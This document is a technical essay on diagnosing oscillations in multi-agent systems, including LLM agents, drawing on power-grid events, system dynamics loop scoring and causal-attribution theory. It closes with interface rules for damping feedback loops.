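The simplest test is to run each agent alone, with the other agents' outputs held steady. An agent that still oscillates has a fault of its own. (The 5G experiment lacked this control for its energy agent.) An agent that stays stable may still be faulty, because some faults appear only in response to particular messages. Replaying messages from the run that went wrong can expose those faults.

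An agent running alone should also do as much work as it did in the group. Otherwise, a change that the work alone would produce can be mistaken for an effect of interaction. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave eight copies of a Qwen model a personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of conversation about a budget. Their answers shifted by 0.917 points more than those of copies that did nothing in between, and by 0.912 points more in a second scenario. Copies that worked alone with the same number of model calls also shifted more than the idle copies, by 0.688 and 0.713 points, about three quarters as much. The difference between conversing and working alone was not statistically significant.

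Another test is to replace the suspected agent with a competent one. If several replacements, built on different models, all produce the same swings, the original agent is probably not the cause. If the swings stop, the fault could still be in either the agent or the loop. In the earlier example with a two-round delay, replacing an agent that corrects 70% of the error with one that corrects 50% would stop the oscillation, even though both agents may meet their specifications. A stronger agent can also make matters worse, as Jiang and colleagues found in the beer game.

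The engineer can test the connections by leaving every policy alone and changing the delay, the number of agents or the fraction of each requested change that the interface applies. Power grids are a close parallel because distant generators can swing against one another through the lines that join them. In *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026) used a model of the western North American grid that reproduces the August 1996 blackout. They removed three lines between Oregon and California, one at a time. With all three lines in place, the damping ratio was 4.8%, so each swing was about 26% smaller than the one before. Removing either of two lines reduced the ratio to about 2%, but removing only the third made it −4.1%, so each swing was about 29% larger than the one before.

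Venkatasubramanian and colleagues also describe real oscillations in the eastern grid on April 6, 2026. The oscillations began when a line near several solar plants went out of service for maintenance, and they died out when it returned. Early analysis suggests that the plants' controllers became unstable in combination with the weakened grid. Because the oscillations also stopped when the line returned, coincidence is less likely than if they had only started when it went out.

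A change in the connections can also hide an agent fault. A faulty agent's output may swing at a frequency that the loop amplifies. Changing the delay then changes which frequencies the loop amplifies, so the swings shrink although the agent is still faulty. If the agent is a language model, it may also respond more cautiously to a log with an old timestamp, in which case the engineer has changed the agent's response as well as the delay.

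In the remaining test, the engineer removes outside disturbances, such as changes in customer demand, once the swings have begun. If the swings continue, something inside the group sustains them, but the cause could be an unstable loop or a single agent with a periodic fault. If they fade, the loop is probably stable, though it may have greatly amplified the disturbances. The engineer has to wait long enough to tell slowly fading swings from permanent ones.

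It matters that the swings have already begun, because an unstable loop can stay at its equilibrium if nothing disturbs it. Random sampling in language models also keeps disturbing the loop. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness but can change the group's behaviour in other ways, as it did in Okawa's debates.

### All four tests in one experiment

A factorial design tests every policy under every form of coupling, so when one comparison is ambiguous, another can resolve it. Suppose an engineer suspects one agent in a group that manages a pool of servers. The engineer tests the original agent and a competent replacement under three conditions: alone, in the group with current reports, and in the group with old reports. Outside demand varies at first and then stays constant.

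The figures below are invented. They give the size of the swings in the agent's requests, in servers, after demand has become constant.

| Policy | Coupling | Loop fault | Agent fault | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | alone | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Original | current reports | 6 | 41 | 20 |
| Original | old reports | 60 | 43 | 120 |
| Replacement | alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Replacement | current reports | 5 | 6 | 5 |
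| Replacement | old reports | 57 | 5 | 30 |

When the fault is in the loop, old reports cause large swings with either agent. When the fault is in the agent, the original agent swings under every condition and the replacement never does. In the mixed case, the original agent makes the swings four times as large regardless of the coupling, and old reports make them six times as large with either agent.

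Even these complete results don't give a unique division of blame in the mixed case. Repairing both faults reduces the swings from 120 servers to 5, a drop of 115. Replacing the agent removes 90 of the 115 (78%) if the engineer does it first, but only 15 (13%) if the engineer updates the reports first. In either order, replacing the agent divides the swings by four and updating the reports divides them by six, so these ratios describe the result better than percentages of blame.

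If instead large swings appeared only when the original agent received old reports, as in the example of the 70% and 50% corrections, changing either the policy or the delay would stop the swings. The agent would be at fault only if its specification required it to tolerate such a delay.

Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, because interacting agents are not independent. Zheng and colleagues analyse their results this way and note that an exact two-sided test with three runs per condition can't give a p-value below 0.10. With four runs per condition, the minimum is about 0.03, which requires every run in one condition to exceed every run in the other.

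Experiments with language models already use parts of this design. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) changes only what the prompts tell agents about one another, while keeping the messages they can see and the rules for exchanging them fixed. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes testing three sets of negotiation rules with at least three models, in same-model and mixed-model pairs. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), the choice of protocol explained 44% of the variation in the quality of the agents' work when the model and tasks were the same. However, a protocol that improves quality does not necessarily make a loop more stable.

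### Forced and natural oscillations

Power engineers have to make the same distinction when a grid starts to oscillate. A natural oscillation comes from the interaction of the grid's components and persists if poorly damped. A forced oscillation comes from a persistent periodic disturbance, often caused by one faulty device. According to *Feasibility of Pareto-Improving Damping Control of Forced Oscillations* (2026), engineers widely regard disconnecting the source as the best remedy for a forced oscillation.

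*Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), a report by NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, describes how a bad connection gave the controls of a Florida steam turbine a false voltage reading on January 11, 2019. The controls closed the turbine's valves, which made the apparent imbalance disappear, then reopened them and detected the imbalance again, repeating this cycle about every four seconds. The turbine's output swung by about 200 MW, and power swings reached about 50 MW as far away as New England. Some operators took other generators off automatic control, which didn't help. The swings ended after 18 minutes, when the plant shut the turbine down.

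The turbine had a small feedback loop of its own, so this is an agent fault only if one treats the whole turbine as the agent. The estimated damping during the event was also misleadingly close to zero, as in a grid on the verge of instability, although NERC found that the underlying natural mode was well damped. A forced oscillation looks undamped because its source keeps driving it.

The largest swings may also occur far from the source. *Locating the source of forced oscillations in transmission power grids* (2022) describes a 2005 event in which a 20 MW oscillation from Alberta produced 200 MW swings on the lines between California and Oregon. This resembles the mixed case in the invented table, because one source drove the oscillation and the grid amplified it.

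Sun and Wang (2026), in *Source–Grid Coupling in Power System Oscillations*, show that grid records alone can't distinguish a device that responds to the grid from one that replays the same signal, because both produce identical records. A deliberate disturbance can distinguish them. In a simulation, Sun and Wang changed a generator's voltage setting for an eighth of a second, which altered the signal from a source that received feedback but not from one that didn't.

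Shortcuts did badly in the same study. One classified an oscillation as natural if its frequency was within 0.02 Hz of a natural mode, and it mislabelled all 200 noisy trials of an oscillation with a one-way source. Another fitted a model with the wrong kind of source and falsely detected feedback in all 200 trials. Engineers who run AI agents have an advantage here because they can usually log and replay the agents' inputs.

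In a large grid, whether the loop or an agent was at fault can remain in dispute long after the event. On April 28, 2025, about half an hour before a blackout in Spain and Portugal, a 0.63 Hz oscillation lasted about five minutes. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), which had its own conduct to defend, blamed possible anomalies inside a power plant. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, attributes the oscillation to malfunctioning controls at one unnamed solar plant. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) says the official European report describes a forced oscillation caused by a converter, the electronics that connect such a plant to the grid. But Kritzinger (2026), in *Modern system, modern rules*, takes the official report to mean that several devices destabilised one another and that none of them had to malfunction.

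Venkatasubramanian and colleagues estimate that damping at this frequency rose from near zero to about 6% as the oscillation ended, and they credit the operators' actions. This can't settle the dispute because, as the Florida event shows, a forced oscillation would also have looked undamped until its source stopped. The operators also reconnected lines and reduced exports during the oscillations. They reduced exports by cutting solar generation in the south, Bialek notes, so they may have changed the devices and the connections together. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official report, identifies no single root cause of the blackout and leaves questions of liability to national authorities.

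### Which agents take part

A search for one faulty device can correctly find none. The source-location method in *Using Effective Generator Impedance for Forced Oscillation Source Location* (2017) found that none of the generators it examined was the source of a simulated natural oscillation. *Interharmonic Power* (2024) explains that such an oscillation has participants but, strictly speaking, no single source.

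Engineers use participation factors to measure how much each component takes part in a mode. *A Note on Local Mode-in-State Participation Factors for Nonlinear Systems* (2018) credits the idea to Verghese, Pérez-Arriaga and Schweppe, who developed it to analyse large power grids. The calculation uses two eigenvectors of the response matrix. The right eigenvector v gives the relative size of the mode in each component, and the left eigenvector w gives how strongly a disturbance to each component excites the mode. The version in *An Open Source Simulink Based Program for Simulating Power Systems* (2020) gives component k the factor

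pₖ = |vₖ| |wₖ| / Σ |vⱼ| |wⱼ|

For the loop with responses of 0.5 and 2.4, the growing mode has an eigenvalue of √1.2, or 1.095. Its right eigenvector is (1, 2.19) and its left eigenvector is (1, 0.456). Multiplying the matching entries gives 1 for each agent, so each has a participation factor of one half. Changing the units doesn't affect these factors, because it multiplies an entry in one eigenvector and divides the matching entry in the other by the same amount. The factors are one half for any two agents that react only to each other, so they can't show which agent is at fault here either.

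Participation factors become more useful when agents also retain part of their own deviation. Suppose one agent retains 90% of its deviation each round, another retains 10%, and each picks up 40% of the other's. Either agent would settle alone, but together they have a growing mode with an eigenvalue of 1.066. The participation factors are 0.85 for the first agent and 0.15 for the second. Cutting the first agent's retention from 90% to 80% lowers the eigenvalue to 0.98 and stabilises the pair. Cutting the second agent's from 10% to zero lowers it only to 1.05, so the pair remains unstable.

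This agrees with *Lyapunov modal analysis and participation factors with applications to small-signal stability* (2019), which relates the factors to how sensitive an eigenvalue is to entries in the matrix. Based on the factors, the first agent is the better place to reduce retention, but that agent may need its long memory to do its job.

### Scoring the loops

System dynamics, a field that studies feedback through simulation models, has methods that score loops instead of components. One is "Loops that Matter", which Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, introduced. It first scores each link by how much one input contributed to the latest change in an output. If z depends on x and other inputs, the score for the link from x to z is

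|Δₓz / Δz| × sign(Δₓz / Δx)

Here Δz is the actual change in z, and Δₓz is the change that would have occurred if only x had changed. In one of the paper's examples, z = 2x + y. When x rises from 5 to 7 and y from 4 to 5, z rises from 14 to 19. If only x had changed, z would have risen to 18, an increase of 4 instead of 5, so the link from x scores 4/5. The link from y scores 1/5. A loop's score is the product of the scores of its links.

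For a hypothetical pair of agents, suppose a drafting agent sets the length of its next draft at 0.4 times the current length, plus 32 words per comment, minus 240. The reviewing agent makes one comment for every 40 words. At 1,200 words and 30 comments, the length stays the same. Now the draft grows to 1,280 words and draws 32 comments, so the next draft has 1,296 words instead of 1,200. The engineer scores the two loops as follows:

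1. Replay the drafting agent with the new draft but the old 30 comments. It writes 1,232 words, so the direct link from the current draft to the next contributed 32 of the 96 extra words and scores 1/3.
2. Replay it with the old draft but the new 32 comments. It writes 1,264 words, so the link from the comments contributed 64 extra words and scores 2/3.
3. Multiply around each loop. The comments depend only on the draft's length, so that link scores 1, and the loop through the reviewing agent scores 1 × 2/3 = 2/3. The loop through the drafting agent's own text scores 1/3.

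The loop through the reviewing agent has a gain of 0.8 and the other loop has a gain of 0.4, so neither would run away by itself. Together they give a gain of 1.2, and the loop through the reviewing agent produced two thirds of the growth.

Loop scores describe how a change came about, and they can't replace a stability test. An isolated loop always scores 1 in magnitude, whether its gain is 0.2 or 1.2, and every score is zero at equilibrium because nothing is changing. Schoenberg and colleagues warn that the scores may be uninformative when outside forces dominate, as in a forced oscillation. In the original method, scores could become very large near equilibrium. *Improving Loops that Matter* (Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein, 2023) revised the formula for accumulating quantities so that the scores no longer depend on how a modeller divides up the flows.

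To use the method on AI agents, an engineer would need logs of every input and output in each round, including messages, memory, tool results and instructions, along with the model version and sampling settings. The engineer could then replay an agent with one input from the current round and the others from the previous round. As in measurements of loop gain, the engineer would have to repeat each replay many times and give every text a numerical score. The engineer would also have to check that the old and new inputs made sense together. For example, a new comment about a paragraph missing from the old draft could produce a reply that would never occur in normal use.

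The engineer also has to find the loops before scoring them. Five agents that all read one another form 84 loops, not counting each agent's own memory, and ten form more than 1.1 million. *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020) describes a search that follows the links with the highest scores first and stops once it has found the important loops. The search can follow only links that appear in the logs, so it would miss every loop that passes through an unrecorded shared file.

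## The case for attributing instability to the loop

An engineer can often stop an instability by changing either an agent or the connections between agents. Experiments can establish that both repairs work, but to call one factor the cause, the engineer also needs a rule for choosing between them. The case for choosing the loop has four premises:

1. Each agent's response met the standard that applied to it.
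2. Changing the coupling, while leaving every policy alone, removes the instability.
3. Replacing the agents with other acceptable ones does not.
4. Engineers should attribute a failure to the factor whose reasonable change would have prevented it, whichever acceptable agents were running.

If all four premises hold, engineers should attribute the instability to the loop and not to any agent. The premises about changing the coupling and replacing the agents are empirical, while the rule for attributing failures is normative. Premise 1 is both, because an engineer can measure whether an agent meets a standard, but somebody has to choose the standard. That choice also determines which replacements count as acceptable.

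The table applies the delay limits derived earlier to one agent that corrects an error using old reports.

| Share of the error the agent corrects | Reports two rounds old | Reports one round old | Current reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | settles | settles | settles |
| 70% | swings grow | settles | settles |
| 120% | swings grow | swings grow | settles |

Suppose the agent corrects 70% of the error and the standard allows anything from 65% to 90%. The argument then succeeds, because every acceptable agent is unstable with reports two rounds old and stable with reports one round old. If the standard also allows 50%, the claim about replacements fails, because an agent that corrects 50% would be stable even with the older reports. If the standard allows 120%, reports one round old would stabilize the original agent but not all of its possible replacements. Premise 2 must therefore be strengthened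 to require that the change in coupling also work for every acceptable replacement.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides roughly the kind of evidence that premise 2 requires. Its experiments keep the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed and change only features of their interaction, such as who communicates with whom. However, one of these features is the group's composition, and changing it can amount to replacing agents.

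Some automated methods for diagnosing failures can't attribute a failure to the loop. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, attributes each failure to the agent that acted at the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. Suppose two agents' messages keep growing until one exceeds a length limit. Failure became inevitable only with the last message if the agents could have written any reply, but with the first disturbance if they could write only what their policies dictate. Either way, this criterion selects an agent because of its place in the sequence. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models persistent loops between agents, but only to narrow down the candidates before naming one agent and one step.

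### Norms in causal judgement

Under a common test of causation, something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, both the strong correction and the old reports are causes in the example above. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, explain why people often name only one cause in such cases. They distinguish causal structure, meaning what would happen under each possible intervention, from the judgement that one event caused another. They argue that the structure is objective once someone has chosen suitable variables. The judgement also depends on what people consider normal, which includes both what usually happens and what the rules require.

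One of their examples is an experiment by Knobe and Fraser. An administrative assistant and a professor each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving the receptionist with none to write down an important message. The department allows assistants to take pens but not professors. Participants rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from −3 to +3, and the average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. When other researchers repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the ratings were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. In a version where the professor was also allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done nothing different.

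Halpern and Hitchcock rank causes by imagining, for each one, a situation in which changing it prevents the outcome. The more normal that situation is, the better the cause. To apply this to the oscillation, let S be 1 if the agent corrects 70% and 0 if it corrects 50%. Let D be 1 if the reports are two rounds old and 0 if they are one round old. The swings grow (O = 1) only if both are 1, so

O = min(S, D)

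The pen example has the same equation. If the operator had promised reports no more than one round old, the situation with newer reports is the more normal one, so the method favours the delay as the cause. If the agent's specification limited corrections to 50%, the method favours the strong correction. If neither the delay nor the strong correction broke a rule and both are equally common, the method doesn't favour either.

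Halpern and Hitchcock leave feedback out of their models to keep the exposition simple. The equation above has no feedback because it treats the whole run as one outcome. A more detailed model could give every round its own variables, so that each variable depends only on earlier ones.

The pen experiment suggests that engineers may be too quick to blame an agent when it is the only part of the loop that can break a rule. An agent often has a written specification, but there may be no rule about how old its reports can be.

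In a passage that Halpern and Hitchcock quote, John Stuart Mill rejects this kind of selection, arguing that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that nobody is entitled to single one out. Halpern and Hitchcock agree that causal structure doesn't privilege any one condition. But they also cite a proposal by Hitchcock and Knobe that people single out causes to find suitable targets for corrective action. This purpose supports premise 4, which is about finding a change that would have prevented the failure. It doesn't prove that premise 4 is the right rule, and Halpern and Hitchcock leave open which norms ought to influence causal judgements.

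### Choosing the standard

The standard in premise 1 could decide the argument. Almost any agent meets a lenient standard, but if the standard forbids agents from ever destabilising a group, at least one agent violates it whenever the group becomes unstable. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that nobody can tell who broke a norm such as "don't cause problems" without first deciding who caused the problem. A useful standard therefore has to exist before the failure, and an engineer has to be able to check whether an agent met it without knowing the cause. "Correct no more than 5% of any excess" meets these conditions, unlike "never make the group unstable".

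A standard can meet these conditions and still be inadequate. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers were told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave the controls unchanged after any fault. Catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling, when it received a warning about low oil in a gearbox. The computer kept the water flow low, as specified, and the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

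No component had failed. In Leveson's model, accidents happen when the control system doesn't enforce the constraints needed for safety. Here the missing constraint was that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does. But Leveson would enforce it by adding a requirement that the software open the water valve before the catalyst valve. A program can therefore meet its specification and still be the right part to change, and we can't tell from premise 1 where to make the repair.

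Another objection is that a good policy should tolerate other agents, which is reasonable up to a point. A standard can require an agent to remain stable with reports three rounds old, or alongside ten copies of itself, and an agent that fails under those conditions is at fault. But an agent designed to tolerate any number of others and any delay would correct errors so slowly that it would be nearly useless. For 1,000 agents to share a resource safely with reports two rounds old, each could correct only about 0.06% of the error per round. One such agent running alone would need more than 1,100 rounds to halve an error. Designers therefore need to know how many agents and how much delay to expect, and if the operator exceeds those figures, the agents are not at fault for the resulting instability.

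### Gain, omissions and learning

Critics could also object that the loop gain comes from the agents' own responses. When a reviewing agent with a response of 0.5 and a drafting agent with a response of 2.4 exchange messages directly, the loop gain of 1.2 is the product of their two responses. Attributing the instability to the loop may then seem the same as attributing it to both agents.

One reply is that neither response makes the loop unstable without the other, so the instability belongs to the combination. This doesn't fully defend premise 2, because the only way to change the coupling here is to add something, such as a program that passes on 80% of the extra comments and lowers the gain to 0.96. The supposed cause is therefore an omission, the absence of damping. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss flowers that die in hot weather after a neighbour didn't water them. On one view they describe,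 this omission is a cause only if the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. If every omission counted equally, all the other neighbours would have caused the deaths too. On this view, the absence of damping is a good candidate for the cause only if somebody had a duty to provide it. The case for blaming the loop is stronger when someone has chosen an unsuitable delay or added too many agents.

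Learning raises a different problem, since premise 2 assumes that the policies stay fixed. Suppose an agent that corrects 70% of the error becomes stable when an operator gives it reports that are one round old instead of two. If the agent then learns to correct 110%, the swings return. An engineer can check for this by testing the repair with the agents' weights and memory frozen, then testing it again after the agents have had time to adapt. If the repair works only while the agents are frozen, their learning rule contributes to the instability.

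Leveson warns that safeguards tend to erode as people and organisations adapt, and describes accidents in which one part of a system changes but another part that depends on it does not. The Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight, used the same inertial reference system software as the Ariane 4 but followed a different trajectory.

### Pilots and aircraft

Aviation engineers have faced the same question about blame. A pilot's corrections and an aircraft's responses can combine into a dangerous oscillation, which engineers traditionally called a "pilot-induced oscillation" (PIO). The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) adopted the broader term "aircraft-pilot coupling", partly to avoid presuming that the pilot was to blame and partly to include motions that don't oscillate. It kept the abbreviation PIO but had it stand for "pilot-involved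 oscillation".

The older name had some basis, because an aircraft with its automatic controls is usually stable until the pilot tries to control it closely, so the oscillation would not occur without the pilot. On January 26, 1960, a T-38 training jet and its automatic stability system developed a small oscillation while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. The pilot switched off the part of the system that controlled pitch and tried to steady the aircraft by hand. Within about one cycle, a new oscillation reached ±5 g, and it grew to ±8 g, close to the aircraft's design limits. It ended when the pilot stopped trying to correct it.

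The National Research Council nevertheless concluded that most severe events result from deficiencies in the aircraft's design. In its view, most events attributed to pilot error happened because the coupling misled the pilot into making matters worse. Investigators can often find a sequence of actions that would have saved the situation, but the pilot typically could not have worked it out and carried it out in time. Premise 4 therefore requires a *reasonable* change. Pilots also cannot always correct more gently, because tasks such as landing and refuelling in the air require fast, precise control.

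The study only partly supports blaming the loop. It attributes most of the responsibility to the aircraft, especially the flight control system, which is both one of the interacting parts and the pilot's interface. With electronic controls, for example, the pilot may not be able to tell from the stick that the control surfaces are already moving as fast as they can. The study also says some events are "properly ascribed to pilot error", because the pilot controls the aircraft in a way that doesn't suit the task. According to the National Research Council, meeting the existing requirements did not guarantee that these events would be prevented or even recognised.

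Test pilots illustrate a difficulty with premise 3, because they adapt quickly to new aircraft and may compensate for a design flaw without noticing it. A test pilot's smooth flight doesn't show that an ordinary pilot who couldn't fly the same aircraft smoothly was at fault. Replacement agents should likewise resemble those that will normally do the job. Misplaced blame can also hide evidence. Airline and other operational pilots often attribute these oscillations to their own lack of skill, and the Council suspected that they reported fewer of them as a result.

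### The people who choose the connections

Attributing a failure to a loop may hide who chose the loop's delay. Shapira and colleagues observe that when agents trigger one another, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. Leveson describes a similar problem at a steel plant, where a broken signal between two departments went unrepaired because each was waiting for the other to fix it.

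The remedy is to name the faulty connection and whoever could have changed it. "The reports were ten minutes old because the operations team wanted to save money" identifies a decision that "the system became unstable" leaves out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that developers should anticipate feedback loops and set the rules by which agents share information, and that deployers should stay within those rules. Under this arrangement, a deployer who adds delay beyond the developer's limit is responsible for the result, even if every agent works as designed.

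Leveson would probably object to naming either the loop or an agent as *the* cause. Investigators who want to assign blame often stop tracing events backwards once they find someone suitable. For the 1995 crash of an airliner near Cali, Colombia, Leveson lists seven explanations of how the pilot came to enter the wrong navigation code. They range from pilot error to the lack of an international standard, and each fits the events. Leveson's model instead examines every level of control, from equipment to government. Leveson acknowledges that the model will probably be of little use in lawsuits because it doesn't blame a person or group. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson again argues that older safety methods rest on incomplete assumptions about the causes of accidents. Leveson's argument supports looking beyond the agents but not the search for a single best cause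 in premise 4, although an operator who can make only one repair still has to rank the options.

### Three hard cases

For the $23 million book, both the loop and the sellers' programs were at fault. Neither seller's rule would have kept raising its price if the other's price had stayed fixed, but either seller could have stopped the increase with a price cap, without knowing the other's rule.

The missing cap was a weakness even without feedback. If a rival had typed $1,000,000 by mistake, bordeebook's program would have set its price at $1,270,589. Testing that program alone could have revealed this, and a standard requiring sensible limits would have ruled it out. Premise 3 fails too, because a program with a cap would have been an acceptable replacement.

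The loop still explains why the price grew without anyone making such a mistake. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) notes that Amazon let sellers use algorithms that responded to rivals' prices. Amazon could have imposed a limit on all of them. Whether its failure to do so was a cause depends on whether it had a duty to act, as with the neighbour and the flowers. Less frequent repricing would not have been enough, since the price would still have risen by 27% per cycle.

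The pool of servers became unstable when a thirteenth identical agent joined, and this instability is better attributed to the loop than to any one agent. Removing any of the thirteen would restore stability, so the newest agent's policy is no more to blame than the others'. If the operator had set a limit of twelve agents, the person who added the thirteenth broke that rule.

Changing the policies would also help, but the fix would be fragile. If each agent corrected 4.7% of the error instead of 5%, the total would fall to 61.1%, just below the limit of 61.8%, but a fourteenth agent would raise it to 65.8%. Reducing the age of the reports from two rounds to one would allow up to 19 of the original agents. However, if the standard is "no more than 5%", an agent that corrects 1% is also acceptable, and swapping in just one would stabilise the pool. Premise 3 therefore holds only if replacements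 must correct about as much of the error as the agents they replace.

In supply chains, the evidence again points to both the agents and the loop. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 fail premise 1, since they broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases in the beer games that Long and colleagues ran. Replacing the agents can also help. Amar's rule of passing each order on unchanged avoided amplification when there was no fire. The textbook rule did not, so following an accepted method is not enough to prevent amplification.

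Long and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of changing the model with changing the information it receives, assuming the published percentages come from comparable games. If the cost with GPT-4o mini is 100, telling every company about customer demand lowers it to 62, upgrading to GPT-5 mini lowers it to 30, and doing both lowers it to about 25. Upgrading saves more whether it comes first or second, but sharing demand still saves 18% after the upgrade. Cost is an imperfect measure of stability, though.

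Long and colleagues attribute the instability to both the agents' policies and the delayed, decentralised coordination. These explanations are compatible, since an agent can neglect orders in transit only if deliveries take time. A company can usually change its ordering agent more easily than it can speed up deliveries, so the agent may be the more reasonable place to start, even though the delay is also a cause.

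## Damping a loop at the interface

The operator of a marketplace or a shared server usually can't rewrite the agents that use it, but it can set rules at the interface, where the agents' outputs reach one another. These rules can control how strongly agents respond, how old their information is, how often they act, whether they act at the same moment, and how long a loop runs. Each rule blocks some useful reactions along with the harmful ones.

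### Limiting the size of a response

An interface can lower the loop gain by applying only part of each change an agent requests. If a reviewing agent works from reports that are two rounds old and asks for cuts of 70% of the excess length, the draft's length swings more and more widely. If the interface applies only 80% of each cut, the correction falls to 56%, below the stability limit of 61.8%, and the swings die out. This stops working if the agent learns to ask for a quarter more than it wants, which brings the correction back to 70%.

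A step limit caps the size of a single change. It doesn't affect changes smaller than the cap, so it can't stabilise an unstable equilibrium, but it slows a runaway. If Amazon had let sellers raise prices by at most 5% a day, *The Making of a Fly* would have taken about 14 days to double in price instead of just under three. Under the same limit, a seller whose costs had risen by 20% would need four days to pass on the whole increase.

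Quotas limit what an agent may use or spend over a period, as the budget caps in the beer game did. They can also create extra traffic if agents retry rejected requests. Suppose a server accepts 50 requests a minute, agents make 60 new requests a minute, and they retry every rejected request a minute later. The server then receives 60 requests in the first minute, 70 in the second and 80 in the third, although the rate of new requests hasn't changed.

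Price bounds can move with the market. After the 2010 flash crash, the SEC approved the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which prevents trades in a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5% on either side of this reference price. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. To damp the band's own movement, the plan changes the reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and keeps each new reference price for at least 30 seconds.

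Because the band follows the average, it slows a fall without setting a floor. The pauses can also hinder traders who would correct a wrong price. On August 24, 2015, a day of heavy selling, exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. When some of the shares a fund holds aren't trading, traders have difficulty working out what the fund is worth, so buying it when it looks cheap is risky.

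### Dealing with old information

If every report carries a timestamp, an interface can reject requests that rely on old reports. For the agent that corrects 70% of the error, rejecting requests based on reports more than one round old would prevent the swings. But if every report takes two rounds to arrive, this rule blocks every correction and the error stays the same. A less drastic rule would apply a smaller share of a correction the older its report is.

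An expiry time limits how long a program may reuse a saved copy of something it has read, but programs will often use information that is close to that limit. Suppose an agent adjusts a pool of servers every minute using a copy of the status page that it refreshes every five minutes. It makes five corrections from each reading, so if each one removes 30% of the measured excess, together they remove 150%, and an excess of 100 servers becomes a shortfall of 50. The loop still settles, because each error is half the size of the last. If each correction is 50%, the total is 250% and each error is one and a half times the size of the last. With a fresh reading every minute, the same 50% correction would halve the error each time.

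The interface can also publish a list of pending actions, which are changes that agents have requested but that haven't taken effect. In the beer game, a player who subtracted orders in transit avoided ordering the same beer twice. A shared list lets each agent subtract other agents' orders too. If a pool is 12 servers short and four agents each order 12, the pool ends up 36 over. With a shared list, the first agent orders 12 and the others see that no more are needed.

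The list has to be accurate, though. If a request fails but stays on the list, every agent assumes the missing servers are on their way and the shortage continues, so the entries need expiry times too.

### Waiting, and ignoring small changes

A dwell time prevents an agent from repeating a correction before the last one has shown up in its readings. If reports are two rounds old, an agent that corrects 70% of the error can act once every three rounds. Each reading then includes the effect of the previous correction, so an error of 100 falls to 30 and then to 9. However, the agent reacts more slowly to new disturbances. One that occurs just too late to appear in a reading goes uncorrected for five rounds instead of three.

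In practice it may be unclear whether a dwell time is doing the work, as with the 5G arbiter.

A deadband stops an agent from repeatedly trying to correct errors that it can't remove. Suppose an agent can add or remove servers only in blocks of 10, and its pool starts 6 servers over target. The agent removes a block and is 4 short, then adds a block and is 6 over again, and the cycle repeats. With a deadband of 5 servers, the interface blocks any change when the error is 5 or less, so the pool stops at 4 short. The pool may then stay up to 5 servers away from its target.

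Deadbands don't help much against large disturbances. In the drafting example with a 70% correction and reports two rounds old, ignoring errors of up to 10 words would make almost no difference to the swings that follow a 100-word excess.

### Spreading agents out in time

Suppose 25 agents read a server pool's status on the hour, and each corrects 10% of any excess or shortfall. Together they correct 250% of it, so an excess of 100 servers becomes a shortfall of 150 and, an hour later, an excess of 225. If each agent instead reads the current status and acts at a random time within the hour, it responds only to the excess that earlier agents have left. The original excess of 100 then falls to 100 × 0.9²⁵, or about 7 servers.

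Random timing works here because the readings are fresh. If all 25 agents used the same hourly report, spreading out their corrections would only make the shortfall of 150 appear more gradually. Random timing also fails if changes take too long to appear in the status. Together, the agents correct by about 2.5 times the error per hour, so by the limit for continuous corrections, the pool becomes unstable at a delay of roughly 38 minutes.

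The spreading also delays part of the correction by almost an hour and makes faults harder for engineers to reproduce, because the timing differs in every run. It can fail when there are enough agents, as it did in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

### Ending the loop

A hop limit uses a counter that travels with a message. Each agent adds one to the counter before passing the message on, and the interface blocks the message once the counter exceeds a maximum. A limit of 10 allows 10 replies if every message gets one reply, but 2,046 (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) if every message gets two. Hop limits therefore bound the length of a chain but not the number of replies to each message, and they can cut off a long task that is making progress.

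A loop that restarts unchanged can run away again, as the price of *The Making of a Fly* began to do after its reset.

Email programs have had to avoid loops for decades. The internet standard *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) describes how two programs that answer mail for people who are away can get stuck replying to each other. Each program's notice triggers the other's, so the gain is one and the exchange doesn't end. In a worse case, which programmers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode", each message triggers several more, so the gain is above one.

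Moore's rules deal with both cases. Automatic replies should carry a label, and programs shouldn't answer labelled messages, so the gain between two compliant programs is zero. An out-of-office program should also wait several days, seven by default, before sending the same notice to the same person again. An automatic reply should normally go to only one address, which prevents the multiplication.

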